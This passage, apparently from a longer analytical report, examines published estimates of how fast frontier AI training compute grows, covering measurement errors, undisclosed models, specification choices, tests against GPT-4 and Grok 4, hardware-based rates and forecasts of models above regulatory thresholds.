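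### The compute overhang

Epoch suggests that the slowdown, if it was real, is explained by a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, when machine learning experiments used much less compute than was available. When developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could expand quickly on small but fast-growing clusters of graphics chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain, so growth slowed.

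The timing roughly fits the overhang explanation. Training Google's 2016 translation system took just under 10^22 FLOP, and according to OpenAI, the largest runs went from a handful of chips to as many as 100 between 2012 and 2016. An overhang can be used up only once, so growth could then continue steadily at the slower rate, whereas the rising costs and diminishing returns in Lohn's explanation would keep slowing it.

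Epoch said it lacked the information to tell what caused the slowdown and was not confident in the overhang explanation. It also cautioned that the date of the break and the growth rates around it were not robust. If the overhang explanation is right, the number of chips per training run should have grown much faster before 2018 than after. Epoch's main breakdown of compute into chip speed, chip quantity and training time starts in 2018, so it cannot be used to test this.

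## Errors and gaps in the compute estimates

A regression treats each model's training compute as a known number, but most of these numbers are estimates, and many notable models have no estimate. Errors and gaps distort the growth rate only if they affect some years more than others. Such unevenness has become more likely because leading developers now publish fewer details about how they train their models.

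### How large the errors are

In 2018, OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three. It published five pairs of estimates that compare operation counting with the hardware method.

| Model | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Hardware method (petaflop/s-days) | Hardware ÷ counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
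| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

The largest gap between the estimates is about 40%, and OpenAI's assumptions about chip utilisation could explain most of it. If the operation counts are right, the chips ran at about 23% of peak speed in the architecture search, where OpenAI had assumed 33%, and at about 60% for Deep Speech 2, where it had assumed 50%.

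This check works only for well-documented models, so it provides little evidence that the estimates are accurate for models whose developers disclose almost nothing. It also misses mistakes about which compute counts as part of training. For example, the two published figures for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 250, probably because one omits self-play.

In 2022, Epoch AI expected most of its estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, and it added random noise of that size when resampling. Its database now uses much wider ranges. Each record has one of three labels, and each label stands for a 90% interval.

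| Label | 90% interval | Standard deviation (OOMs) | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 either way | 0.30 | The developer reports compute, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 0.61 | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 0.91 | Chips and training time come from credible ranges |

GPT-4 is in the Speculative group because Epoch relied on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label means GPT-4's training compute was between 6 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could then be anywhere from 1.3x to 15x per year.

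The real error in the compute estimates is probably smaller than 0.91 OOMs. Epoch labels each record by its most uncertain field, which may be model size or dataset size rather than compute. Frontier models also scatter by only about 0.73 OOMs around their trend line, including estimation error, and independent errors of 0.91 OOMs in every estimate would produce more scatter than that.

The scatter may also be modest because some of the inputs are guesses. An analyst who does not know how many chips a developer used may base the guess on comparable models, which places the estimate near the existing trend. The scatter then understates the uncertainty in the estimates, and the confidence interval comes out too narrow.

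### Which errors change the slope

Let e be the error in a model's recorded log compute. Because the fitted slope is a weighted sum of the log compute values, the errors change it by:

change in slope = Σ (t − t̄) e / Σ (t − t̄)²

If errors in the compute estimates are random and average zero at every date, they scatter the points more and widen the confidence interval, but they do not bias the slope. Random errors in release dates would flatten the fitted line, but analysts know those dates almost exactly.

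If every estimate is too high by the same factor, e is a constant. The deviations t − t̄ add up to zero, so the slope does not change and the whole line moves up.

If the error grows steadily, so that e = d × t, the slope rises by exactly d. For example, if estimates start out correct and drift to twice the true value over five years, d is log10 2 / 5 = 0.06 OOMs per year, which multiplies the annual growth factor by 10^0.06 = 1.15. True growth of 4x/year would then appear as 4.6x/year, and a doubling time of 6.0 months as 5.5 months. A drift to twice the true value adds 5% to the annual growth factor if it takes fourteen years and 41% if it takes two.

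An abrupt change can do more damage than a gradual one. If the latest share f of the models is too high by a factor of k, and the models are evenly spaced over T years, then:

change in slope ≈ 6 f (1 − f) × log10 k / T

Doubling the compute estimates for the later half of a five-year period raises the estimated growth rate by 0.09 orders of magnitude per year, which increases the annual growth factor by 23%.

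Number formats could cause this kind of error. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch counts an operation the same in either format. If developers moved to 8-bit training while analysts kept using the 16-bit speed, recent estimates would be half the true value and estimated growth would be too low. Lower utilisation in 8-bit training could partly offset this, since a chip running at 25% of its 8-bit peak does as many operations as one running at 50% of its 16-bit peak.

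Leaving out part of a model's training compute can also make growth look too slow. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of text, as for post-training, which refines the model afterwards. Leaving out post-training then made an estimate about 1% too low. If developers use equal amounts of compute for both, leaving it out halves the estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning models can grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would catch up with a fixed amount of pre-training compute in eight months.

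Estimates based on benchmark scores are probably too high. They rely on how much compute other models needed to reach the same scores, but newer methods need less. Epoch found that the post-training techniques behind reasoning models can cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. Comparing a reasoning model with older models could therefore overstate its compute several times over. To limit this error, Epoch fitted its curves for leading 2024 language models only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

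### Models without an estimate

Only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023 had a compute figure, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch also knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate.

Dropping models without a compute figure does not bias the growth estimate if, among models released at the same time, small and large ones are equally likely to lack one. However, disclosure probably depends on size, because companies that train the largest models have commercial reasons to keep the details private. In its 2022 paper, Epoch listed undisclosed large models among the possible reasons for slow growth in large-scale training runs, along with chip shortages, engineering difficulties and limited budgets. A growing number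 of undisclosed large runs would flatten the estimated trend, as a real slowdown would.

The top-ten rule has the same problem because a model without an estimate cannot enter the ranking. If a third of the largest models have no estimate, the model recorded as tenth is really about fifteenth. A constant share of missing models mostly lowers the trend line, and the slope hardly changed when Epoch varied the group size from five to twenty. A rising share also flattens the line. If missing models gradually halved the average compute of the recorded top ten over five years, growth of 4x/year would appear as 3.5x/year.

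Epoch found that the number of notable base models had grown 12% per year since 2010, while the number with a compute figure had grown 18% per year. In 2023, 63% had a figure, and these growth rates imply that only about a third did in 2010. But the yearly number with a figure has fallen slightly since 2021. If the missing models tend to be large, improving coverage would steepen the frontier trend and a later decline in coverage would flatten it, which could exaggerate a slowdown.

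Epoch's forecast of model counts extends the growth rates of both all notable models and those with a compute estimate. It projects that 140 of 155 notable models, or 90%, will have an estimate by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with developers publishing less. Epoch argues that the difference between the two counts matters little for its forecast, because its scenarios differ by much more.

It is also possible that the undisclosed models are not especially large. Epoch estimated in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs had grown 5x/year. At that rate, compute would have grown 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release. If most undisclosed models are this moderate in size, omitting them affects the top ten less and could even make the average notable model look too large.

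### Models that enter the database late

According to Epoch AI, major models should enter the database within two weeks of release, and its staff add other models during periodic literature reviews. A small model may also need years to collect enough citations to count as notable, whereas the largest models usually qualify at once through their cost or performance.

The most recent months contain too few small models, which makes the trend for notable models too steep until the missing ones are added. If compute grows 4x/year and the average for the latest year is half an order of magnitude too high, the formula for an abrupt error gives about 4.3x/year for a ten-year fit and 5.0x/year for a five-year fit. The real effect would be slightly smaller, because the missing models also reduce that year's weight in the fit.

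In 2022, Epoch argued that adding more small models to its data would shorten the estimated doubling time for recent years, because the training compute of large-scale models was growing more slowly than that of the rest. Adding small models can have this effect if they are spread across the period, but not if most of them come at the end.

Adding small models to the data late has little effect on the top-ten sample, but adding a late estimate for a large model can change it. The new estimate raises the cut-off for models released after the large one, so some of them drop out of the sample.

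The delay between training and release also affects the estimated growth rate if it changes over time, while a constant delay only shifts the trend line sideways. If the delay grew from three months to nine over five years of training, the releases would be spread over five and a half years. Compute that grew 4x/year by training date would then appear to grow 3.5x/year by release date.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the models of 2026

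Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25, about one-eighth of its estimate for Grok 4. Yet in September 2025, Epoch put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5's to be only slightly lower. In the same article, it used an illustrative figure of about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training. At Grok 4's cost per operation, $200 million would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP and $400 million would buy 4 × 10^26. These conversions are rough because OpenAI may have paid more per operation.

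The growth rate depends on which compute estimate is used for GPT-4.5. For a series consisting of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and GPT-4.5, growth is 3.3x per year if GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 4.0x if it used 2 × 10^26 and 4.5x if it used 4 × 10^26.

Epoch's article on GPT-5 concludes that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute. It infers this from OpenAI's incentives. Better post-training allowed a smaller model to outperform GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding. Applying the same techniques at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model. This makes the conclusion plausible, but the article gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5 that could be used in a regression.

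Filling the gap by extrapolating the trend would have produced a large overestimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that compute grew roughly 100-fold with each earlier GPT generation, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to keep up. That is sixteen times Epoch's listed figure for GPT-4.5 and 2.5 times the highest cost-based figure.

Information about 2026 is even more limited. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If growth had continued at 4x/year, the largest run would have been about five times that size by then. The lack of a larger known run could mean that growth paused, developers hid larger runs, or Epoch did not have enough information to estimate them.

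Rough estimates exist for closed models from 2026. One public calculation for Anthropic's Mythos assumes 200,000 H100 chips, or an equivalent number of Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak speed. The result is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice Grok 4's compute. Using the 16-bit peak speed instead would give about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, barely above Grok 4's. The chip count is a guess based on Anthropic's total computing capacity.

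Better data on companies will not establish how much compute they used to train each model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, but each company divides its capacity between research, training and serving users. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including training, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but its 2025 flagship model probably used less training compute than its predecessor.

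### A few uncertain points at the end

The newest estimates have high leverage and can share an error, for example if analysts assume the same number format for all of them. The table is based on the assumptions of true growth of 4x/year, nine frontier models a year, and a threefold error in the same direction for the five newest models.

| Window (years) | Models | Growth if the last five are too high | Growth if the last five are too low |
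|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 4.2x/year | 3.8x/year |
| 4 | 36 | 4.9x/year | 3.3x/year |
| 2 | 18 | 7.7x/year | 2.1x/year |

Five errors could therefore shift a four-year estimate by more than the width of Epoch's 4 to 5x range. A shared error adds to the imprecision that ordinary scatter already causes in short windows. If the five errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical change in the four-year slope would be less than half as large.

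Dropping every Speculative record removes many of the newest and largest models, so the resulting growth rate describes an earlier period. Analysts can instead keep these records and give each model a weight of 1 / (scatter² + error²). If models scatter by 0.7 OOMs around the trend, a Speculative record then counts a little under half as much as a Confident one. Weighting limits the effect of independent errors but does not remove an error that many records share. To see how a shared error would change the growth rate, the analyst has to refit the line with all the doubtful figures raised or lowered together.

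A censored regression can include a model that has no compute estimate, as long as the analyst can set a limit on its compute. For example, the analyst can enter GPT-5 as "below GPT-4.5" and choose the line that makes this limit and the recorded estimates most probable together. An ordinary fit would discard this information, but the limit is as uncertain as the figure for GPT-4.5, which could be anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

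## How the published estimates compare and how well they predicted later models

The main published growth rates run from a doubling every 3.4 months to one every 9.9 months, but nine of the thirteen in the table below, including the most recent, lie between 4.1x and 5.3x per year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fitted a line to 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at its release, and found growth of 4.8x per year. Epoch AI's dashboard gives 5x per year for the same kind of model, and Epoch AI's summary of findings gives that figure a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

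The table omits the Alignment Forum critique's doubling time of more than two years, which comes from comparing individual models rather than from a fitted line.

| Source | Period | Models in the fit | AlphaGo runs | Growth factor | Doubling time (months) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012 to 2018 | 15 well-known systems | AlphaGo Zero kept | 11.5x/year | 3.4 | None published |
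| Epoch AI, 2024 | June 2017 to May 2024 | Notable language models | Not in sample | 9.5x/year | 3.7 | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | Running top ten | Same result either way | 5.3x/year | 5.0 | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | Top ten language models | Not in sample | 5.0x/year | 5.2 | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Epoch AI, dashboard | Since 2020 | Top five language models | Not in sample | 5x/year | 5.2 | 4x to 6x |
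| Epoch AI, run-length analysis | Since 2020 | 42 top-five language models | Not in sample | 4.8x/year | 5.3 | 4.1x to 5.6x |
| Epoch AI, notable-model page | 2010 to September 2025 | 428 notable models | Kept, at lower estimates | 4.7x/year | 5.4 | 4.3x to 5.2x |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2010 to February 2022 | 98 models, low outliers dropped | Kept | 4.4x/year | 5.6 | 3.8x to 5.3x (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018 to May 2024, kinked line | Running top ten | Excluded | 4.2x/year | 5.8 | 3.6x to 4.9x |
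| Epoch AI, chips and training time | Since 2018 | 63 frontier models | Not in sample | 4.2x/year | 5.8 | 3.7x to 4.6x (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 notable models | Kept | 4.1x/year | 5.9 | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018 to May 2024, kinked line | Running top ten | Kept | 3.3x/year | 7.0 | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | September 2015 to February 2022 | 16 large-scale models | Kept | 2.3x/year | 9.9 | 1.6x to 3.0x (95%) |

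Twelve of the thirteen rates come from versions of one database, and many of the fits use mostly the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

The growth estimate for top language models has changed little as data accumulated, and its interval has narrowed. In 2024 it was 5.0x/year, with an interval from 3.1x to 7.3x. A later straight-line fit from 2020, with an R² of 0.91, gives 4.8x/year and an interval from 4.1x to 5.6x. The dashboard's 5x/year estimate probably includes few models from 2026. Epoch AI reports that compute among the top five has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5x/year, so a trend starting in early 2020 would reach that level in late 2025.

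### Specification curves

The table contains only the combinations of choices that analysts happened to publish. Specification-curve and multiverse analyses instead cover every reasonable combination.

The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice and fits every combination. For training compute, the options might be three samples (notable, frontier and language models), three start years, including or excluding AlphaGo, and three types of curve, for a total of 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 specifications. A specification curve plots the 54 growth rates from lowest to highest above a grid that marks which options produced each one. If every fit that starts in 2010 is at the high end, the start year affects the estimate. A multiverse analysis also reports all the results, usually as a histogram or a grid, but puts less emphasis on a single overall test than a specification curve analysis does.

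The spread between the 54 fits is not a confidence interval, because the fits use overlapping data. An analyst can get a confidence interval for the median growth rate by drawing a bootstrap resample, refitting all 54 specifications to it, recording their median, and repeating. The result still depends on which options the analyst listed. Some combinations are duplicates, since excluding AlphaGo changes nothing in a sample of language models.

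There seems to be no published specification curve for training compute. Epoch's 2024 appendix comes closest, with four types of curve fitted to six samples. The next table is an informal version that pairs published estimates differing in one main choice. Its last column gives the ratio between the two projections after five years.

| Choice | Options | Growth factors | Ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
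| Type of model | All notable models, or notable language models since 2017 | 4.1x and 9.5x | About 65 |
| Years covered (2022 data) | September 2012 to February 2022, or only to December 2017 | 4.3x and 9.5x | About 50 |
| Definition of the frontier | Z-score rule, or running top ten | 3.7x and 5.3x | 6 |
| End date of the frontier line | May 2024, or June 2020 | 5.3x and 6.9x | 4 |
| AlphaGo with a kinked line | Kept, or excluded | 3.3x and 4.2x | 3 |
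| Straight line or kink | Kink in 2018, or straight from 2010 | 4.2x and 5.3x | 3 |
| Kink or jump | Kink, or jump, both without AlphaGo | 4.2x and 4.8x | 2 |
| Size of the top group | Top 11, or top 17 | 5.15x and 5.44x | 1.3 |
| Start year (2022 data) | 2012, or 2010 | 4.3x and 4.4x | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo with a straight line from 2010 | Kept, or excluded | 5.26x and 5.30x | 1.04 |

The two largest effects come from fits that include a temporary surge. One covers language models, which were catching up with the rest of the field after 2017, and the other covers the years to December 2017, which end with the AlphaGo runs. Apart from these two rows, the definition of the frontier matters most, with a sixfold difference after five years. The number of models in the top group and the choice between 2010 and 2012 hardly matter.

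Excluding AlphaGo has a threefold effect in one row of the table and a 4% effect in the other. The exclusion matters only when the fitted curve can bend near 2017, so testing one choice at a time can miss the effect of combining them. Epoch AI's current list puts both AlphaGo runs below Google's 2016 translation system. If that is right, neither run was an outlier at the frontier, and the 3.3x/year estimate rests on an error in the data. But the list probably leaves out self-play, in which case the dispute over excluding AlphaGo remains unresolved.

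### Retrodiction from GPT-3

Fits that agree with each other may still predict later models poorly. In 2024, Epoch AI tested its recommended range of 4 to 5x/year by retrodiction. Starting from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020), it calculated how much training compute the largest model should have used when GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra came out, since estimates for both were available for comparison.

Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch also estimated growth rates of 3.2x/year for notable models (2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x/year for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). The table includes projections based on these rates.

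| Growth rate | Data used | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x/year | Notable models to June 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4x/year | Models to May 2024 | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x/year | Models to May 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x/year | Frontier models to June 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Epoch's estimate of actual compute | | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

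GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the 4x and 5x projections. Epoch took this as a sign that the range describes recent growth accurately, but the test is partly circular because the data behind the range already included both models.

Two models among 333 can hardly have changed the slope for notable models, so the circularity matters more for the choice of range. Epoch's 2024 fits ranged from 3.3x to 10.9x/year, and its researchers could see which ones agreed with the largest models before making a recommendation. If they had chosen the 9.5x/year they found for notable language models, the projection for GPT-4 would have been 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times too high.

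The rates from 2020 avoid this problem but predict less well. Epoch called the resulting projection "significantly more uncertain" but still reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. That is fair for the full range, whose ends differ 15-fold by December 2023. But a forecaster in 2020 who cared about the largest runs would naturally have used the frontier rate, which overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of three and Gemini Ultra's by a factor of five.

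### Grok 4 as a test

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, fourteen months after the data for the 2024 estimates ended, so it is a fairer test of their predictions. However, the figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for its training compute relies on vague public statements. The table shows training compute projected from GPT-3 to Grok 4, 5.1 years later, at each published growth rate.

| Growth rate | Last data in the fit | Projected compute, July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with 5 × 10^26 |
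|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11.5x/year | 2018 | 8 × 10^28 | 160 times too high |
| Frontier models, 6.9x/year | June 2020 | 5.9 × 10^27 | 12 times too high |
| Notable models, 3.2x/year | June 2020 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 times too low |
| All models in the 2022 paper, 4.4x/year | February 2022 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.2 times too high |
| Large-scale models in the 2022 paper, 2.3x/year | February 2022 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 times too low |
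| Frontier since 2018 with AlphaGo, 3.3x/year | May 2024 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4 times too low |
| Epoch's range, lower end, 4x/year | May 2024 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.4 times too low |
| Epoch's range, upper end, 5x/year | May 2024 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.3 times too high |
| Frontier straight line from 2010, 5.3x/year | May 2024 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 times too high |

The closest projection of Grok 4's training compute uses the overall trend from Epoch's 2022 paper, published more than three years before the model was released. The same paper's slower trend for large-scale models was off by a factor of 24, which is the best evidence that this trend did not predict how fast the frontier would grow.

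One model cannot distinguish between growth estimates that are close together. If record-setting models typically lie 0.4 orders of magnitude from their trend, as the rolling fits assumed, the 90% range for the compute ratio between two of them extends a factor of about 8.5 above and below the trend. On that assumption, Grok 4 is strong evidence against 11.5x, 6.9x and 2.3x/year but is compatible with anything from 3.2x to 5.3x/year.

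The result also depends on the starting model. A forecaster working in May 2024 would more naturally have started from Gemini Ultra, then the largest known model. From there, growth of 4x/year gives 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 5x/year gives 6.4 × 10^26, and Grok 4's estimated compute falls between the two. Starting from Google's PaLM, the largest known model in April 2022, 5x/year gives 4.8 × 10^26 and 4x/year falls short of the estimate by half. Matching the estimate exactly requires growth of 4.3x/year from GPT-3 or Gemini Ultra, 5.1x from PaLM and 4.0x from GPT-4. Grok 4 therefore supports Epoch's range without favouring either end of it.

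The 2024 rates for single companies predicted later models less accurately, though there is little data to test them. The 2024 estimate for OpenAI's largest models was 5.3x/year, but Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 as 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times GPT-4, or only 3.2x/year over the two years between them. Epoch's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP has a figure about a third as large, which would make growth slower still. For Meta, the 2024 rate of 7.1x/year almost exactly matches the growth from Llama 3-70B in April 2024 to the preview of Llama 4 Behemoth a year later. The match looks like luck, because Meta's largest run grew almost fivefold in the first three months and only 1.4-fold in the next eight.

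Testing the growth estimates against 2026 models would require compute figures that nobody has published with much confidence. If no developer had trained a larger model than Grok 4 by October 2026, growth since GPT-3 would have averaged only 3.2x/year. A public calculation of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos would put that model on the 4x/year line, which reaches that size in June 2026. In a September 2025 headline on its *Our latest work* page, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably not repeat GPT-5's drop in training compute below GPT-4.5, but that remains untested until Epoch has a figure for GPT-6.

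### Growth rates from hardware

Analysts can also estimate growth from the machines that train models, without relying on Epoch's compute estimates. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals. GPT-4 trained in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 trained in 2024 on about 100,000 H100 chips (10^20 FLOP/s). The essay projected that a site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 newer Blackwell chips in 2026 (1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s).

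That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55x/year. Growth was a little faster in the first half (3.7x/year) than in the planned second half (3.3x/year). Later data support the scale of the 2026 figure, which was a forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that is 208 times the GPT-4 system, or 3.8x/year since 2022. This is an upper limit, because a single training run need not use the whole data centre.

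Training compute grows at the same rate as speed only if run length and chip utilization stay constant. Epoch found that runs have lengthened by 1.4x/year. Multiplying this by the 3.55x/year growth in speed gives 5.0x/year, the same as the dashboard's rate for language models. The agreement is encouraging because the chip counts come from a different kind of evidence, but the two estimates are not fully independent, since analysts also use chip counts to estimate compute for some of the models in Epoch's data.

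Other hardware-based figures agree less well. To remove the effect of run length, Epoch AI took 19 frontier models with known training durations and calculated how much compute each would have used in a run of exactly one year. That quantity grew 3.2x/year, with an interval from 2.3x to 4.3x. The same page gives a growth rate of 2.4x/year for the computing power used to train frontier models. This rate appears to combine the chip-speed and chip-quantity slopes from Epoch's breakdown, which were fitted to a different sample of models. After five years, projections from the two rates differ by a factor of four.

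Some estimates that look separate share their inputs. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* reached about 3.4x/year by multiplying growth of 1.35x in chip efficiency, 1.65x in chip production and 1.5x in the share of chips that one run uses. Kumar and Manning also use 3.4x/year, for growth in total AI computing. Their figure comes from a 2024 analysis with the same three numbers, but with the values for efficiency and production swapped. They give it three times the weight of the 6.3x/year in Epoch's historical data, which yields (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 = 4.1x/year. They acknowledge that the weighting is subjective. Their result also describes total AI computing, not single runs.

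Hardware rates are more useful than fitted lines for judging when growth might change, because a fitted line cannot show that part of past growth came from longer runs, which have a practical limit. If runs stopped lengthening at one year, Epoch AI expects they would reach that limit around March 2029, after which its 4.8x/year trend would fall to 3.2x/year unless developers added chips faster. Growth also depends on spending. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the cost of the largest systems has been rising 2.35x/year, which would lead to a $770 billion system by 2030. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve for a given price, about 1.4x/year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that the essay projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

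Construction times may slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion, has been growing 2.2x/year. Extending that trend leads to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, which would delay the cluster to around 2035. Epoch adds that developers may still increase training compute 5x/year for a while by devoting more of their chips to each run.

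Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x/year since 2024, down from roughly 6x/year in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5x/year, the world's total stock of AI computing power will eventually grow no faster than that, and training runs whose compute grows 5x/year will need a rising share of it.

### What the remaining uncertainty costs

A forecaster might accept any growth rate from 3.3x/year (the frontier rate since 2018, with AlphaGo included) to 5.3x/year (the straight-line fit from 2010). Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by 391 and the higher by 4,182, about an 11-fold difference. Starting from Grok 4, the largest training run in July 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the lower rate and 2 × 10^30 at the higher one.

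The same disagreement looks smaller when expressed as the date a run will reach a given size. At 5.3x/year, the largest run passes 10^28 FLOP in April 2027, and at 3.3x/year it does so about nine months later, in January 2028. For 10^30 FLOP, the gap widens to 22 months. A government deciding when to prepare for models of a certain scale can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about the growth rate than a company deciding how large a data centre to build for a fixed date.

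In the short run, uncertainty about the starting model's compute can matter more than uncertainty about the growth rate. If the estimate of Grok 4's compute is off by a factor of three, every projection from it is off by the same factor, whereas projections at 4x and 5x per year take five years to differ by that much.

### Models above regulatory thresholds

The growth rate also affects forecasts of how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds. Epoch AI's forecast projects the largest training run from spending, chip prices and run length, then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below it as in past years. In the median scenario, training compute keeps growing 4.6x per year, and by 2030 the largest cluster costs $200 billion and 235 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

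Two other scenarios give 61 models if spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and 528 if it reaches about $1 trillion. The scenarios also differ in how many models they assume per year and how many near the frontier, so the growth rate alone does not explain the range.

The 22 models from 2025 in Epoch AI's list have a geometric mean training compute of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a scatter of about 1.1 orders of magnitude. A simplified calculation can assume that 60 notable models come out in 2028, with the same scatter around an average that has grown at a constant rate.

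| Threshold | Models above it in 2028 at 3.3x/year | Models above it in 2028 at 5.3x/year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 35 | 47 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3 | 9 |

The faster rate raises the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by about a third, because most of the notable models would pass that level at either rate. It triples the number above 10^28 FLOP, which only the largest runs would exceed. The growth rate therefore matters most for thresholds near the frontier. This is consistent with Epoch's sensitivity analysis, in which the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 depends more on the total number of models and how compute is distributed among them than on spending on the largest run.

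Epoch also tested its method on past data. It extended the average trend in training compute from a cut-off year and compared the predicted number of new models in 2024 with the actual number. Across four high thresholds, the two-year forecasts were off by five models on average and the five-year forecasts by 8.5. In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch predicted ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Its list of notable models, which runs to September 2025, has three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Late additions to the list and undisclosed runs could account for much of the shortfall.
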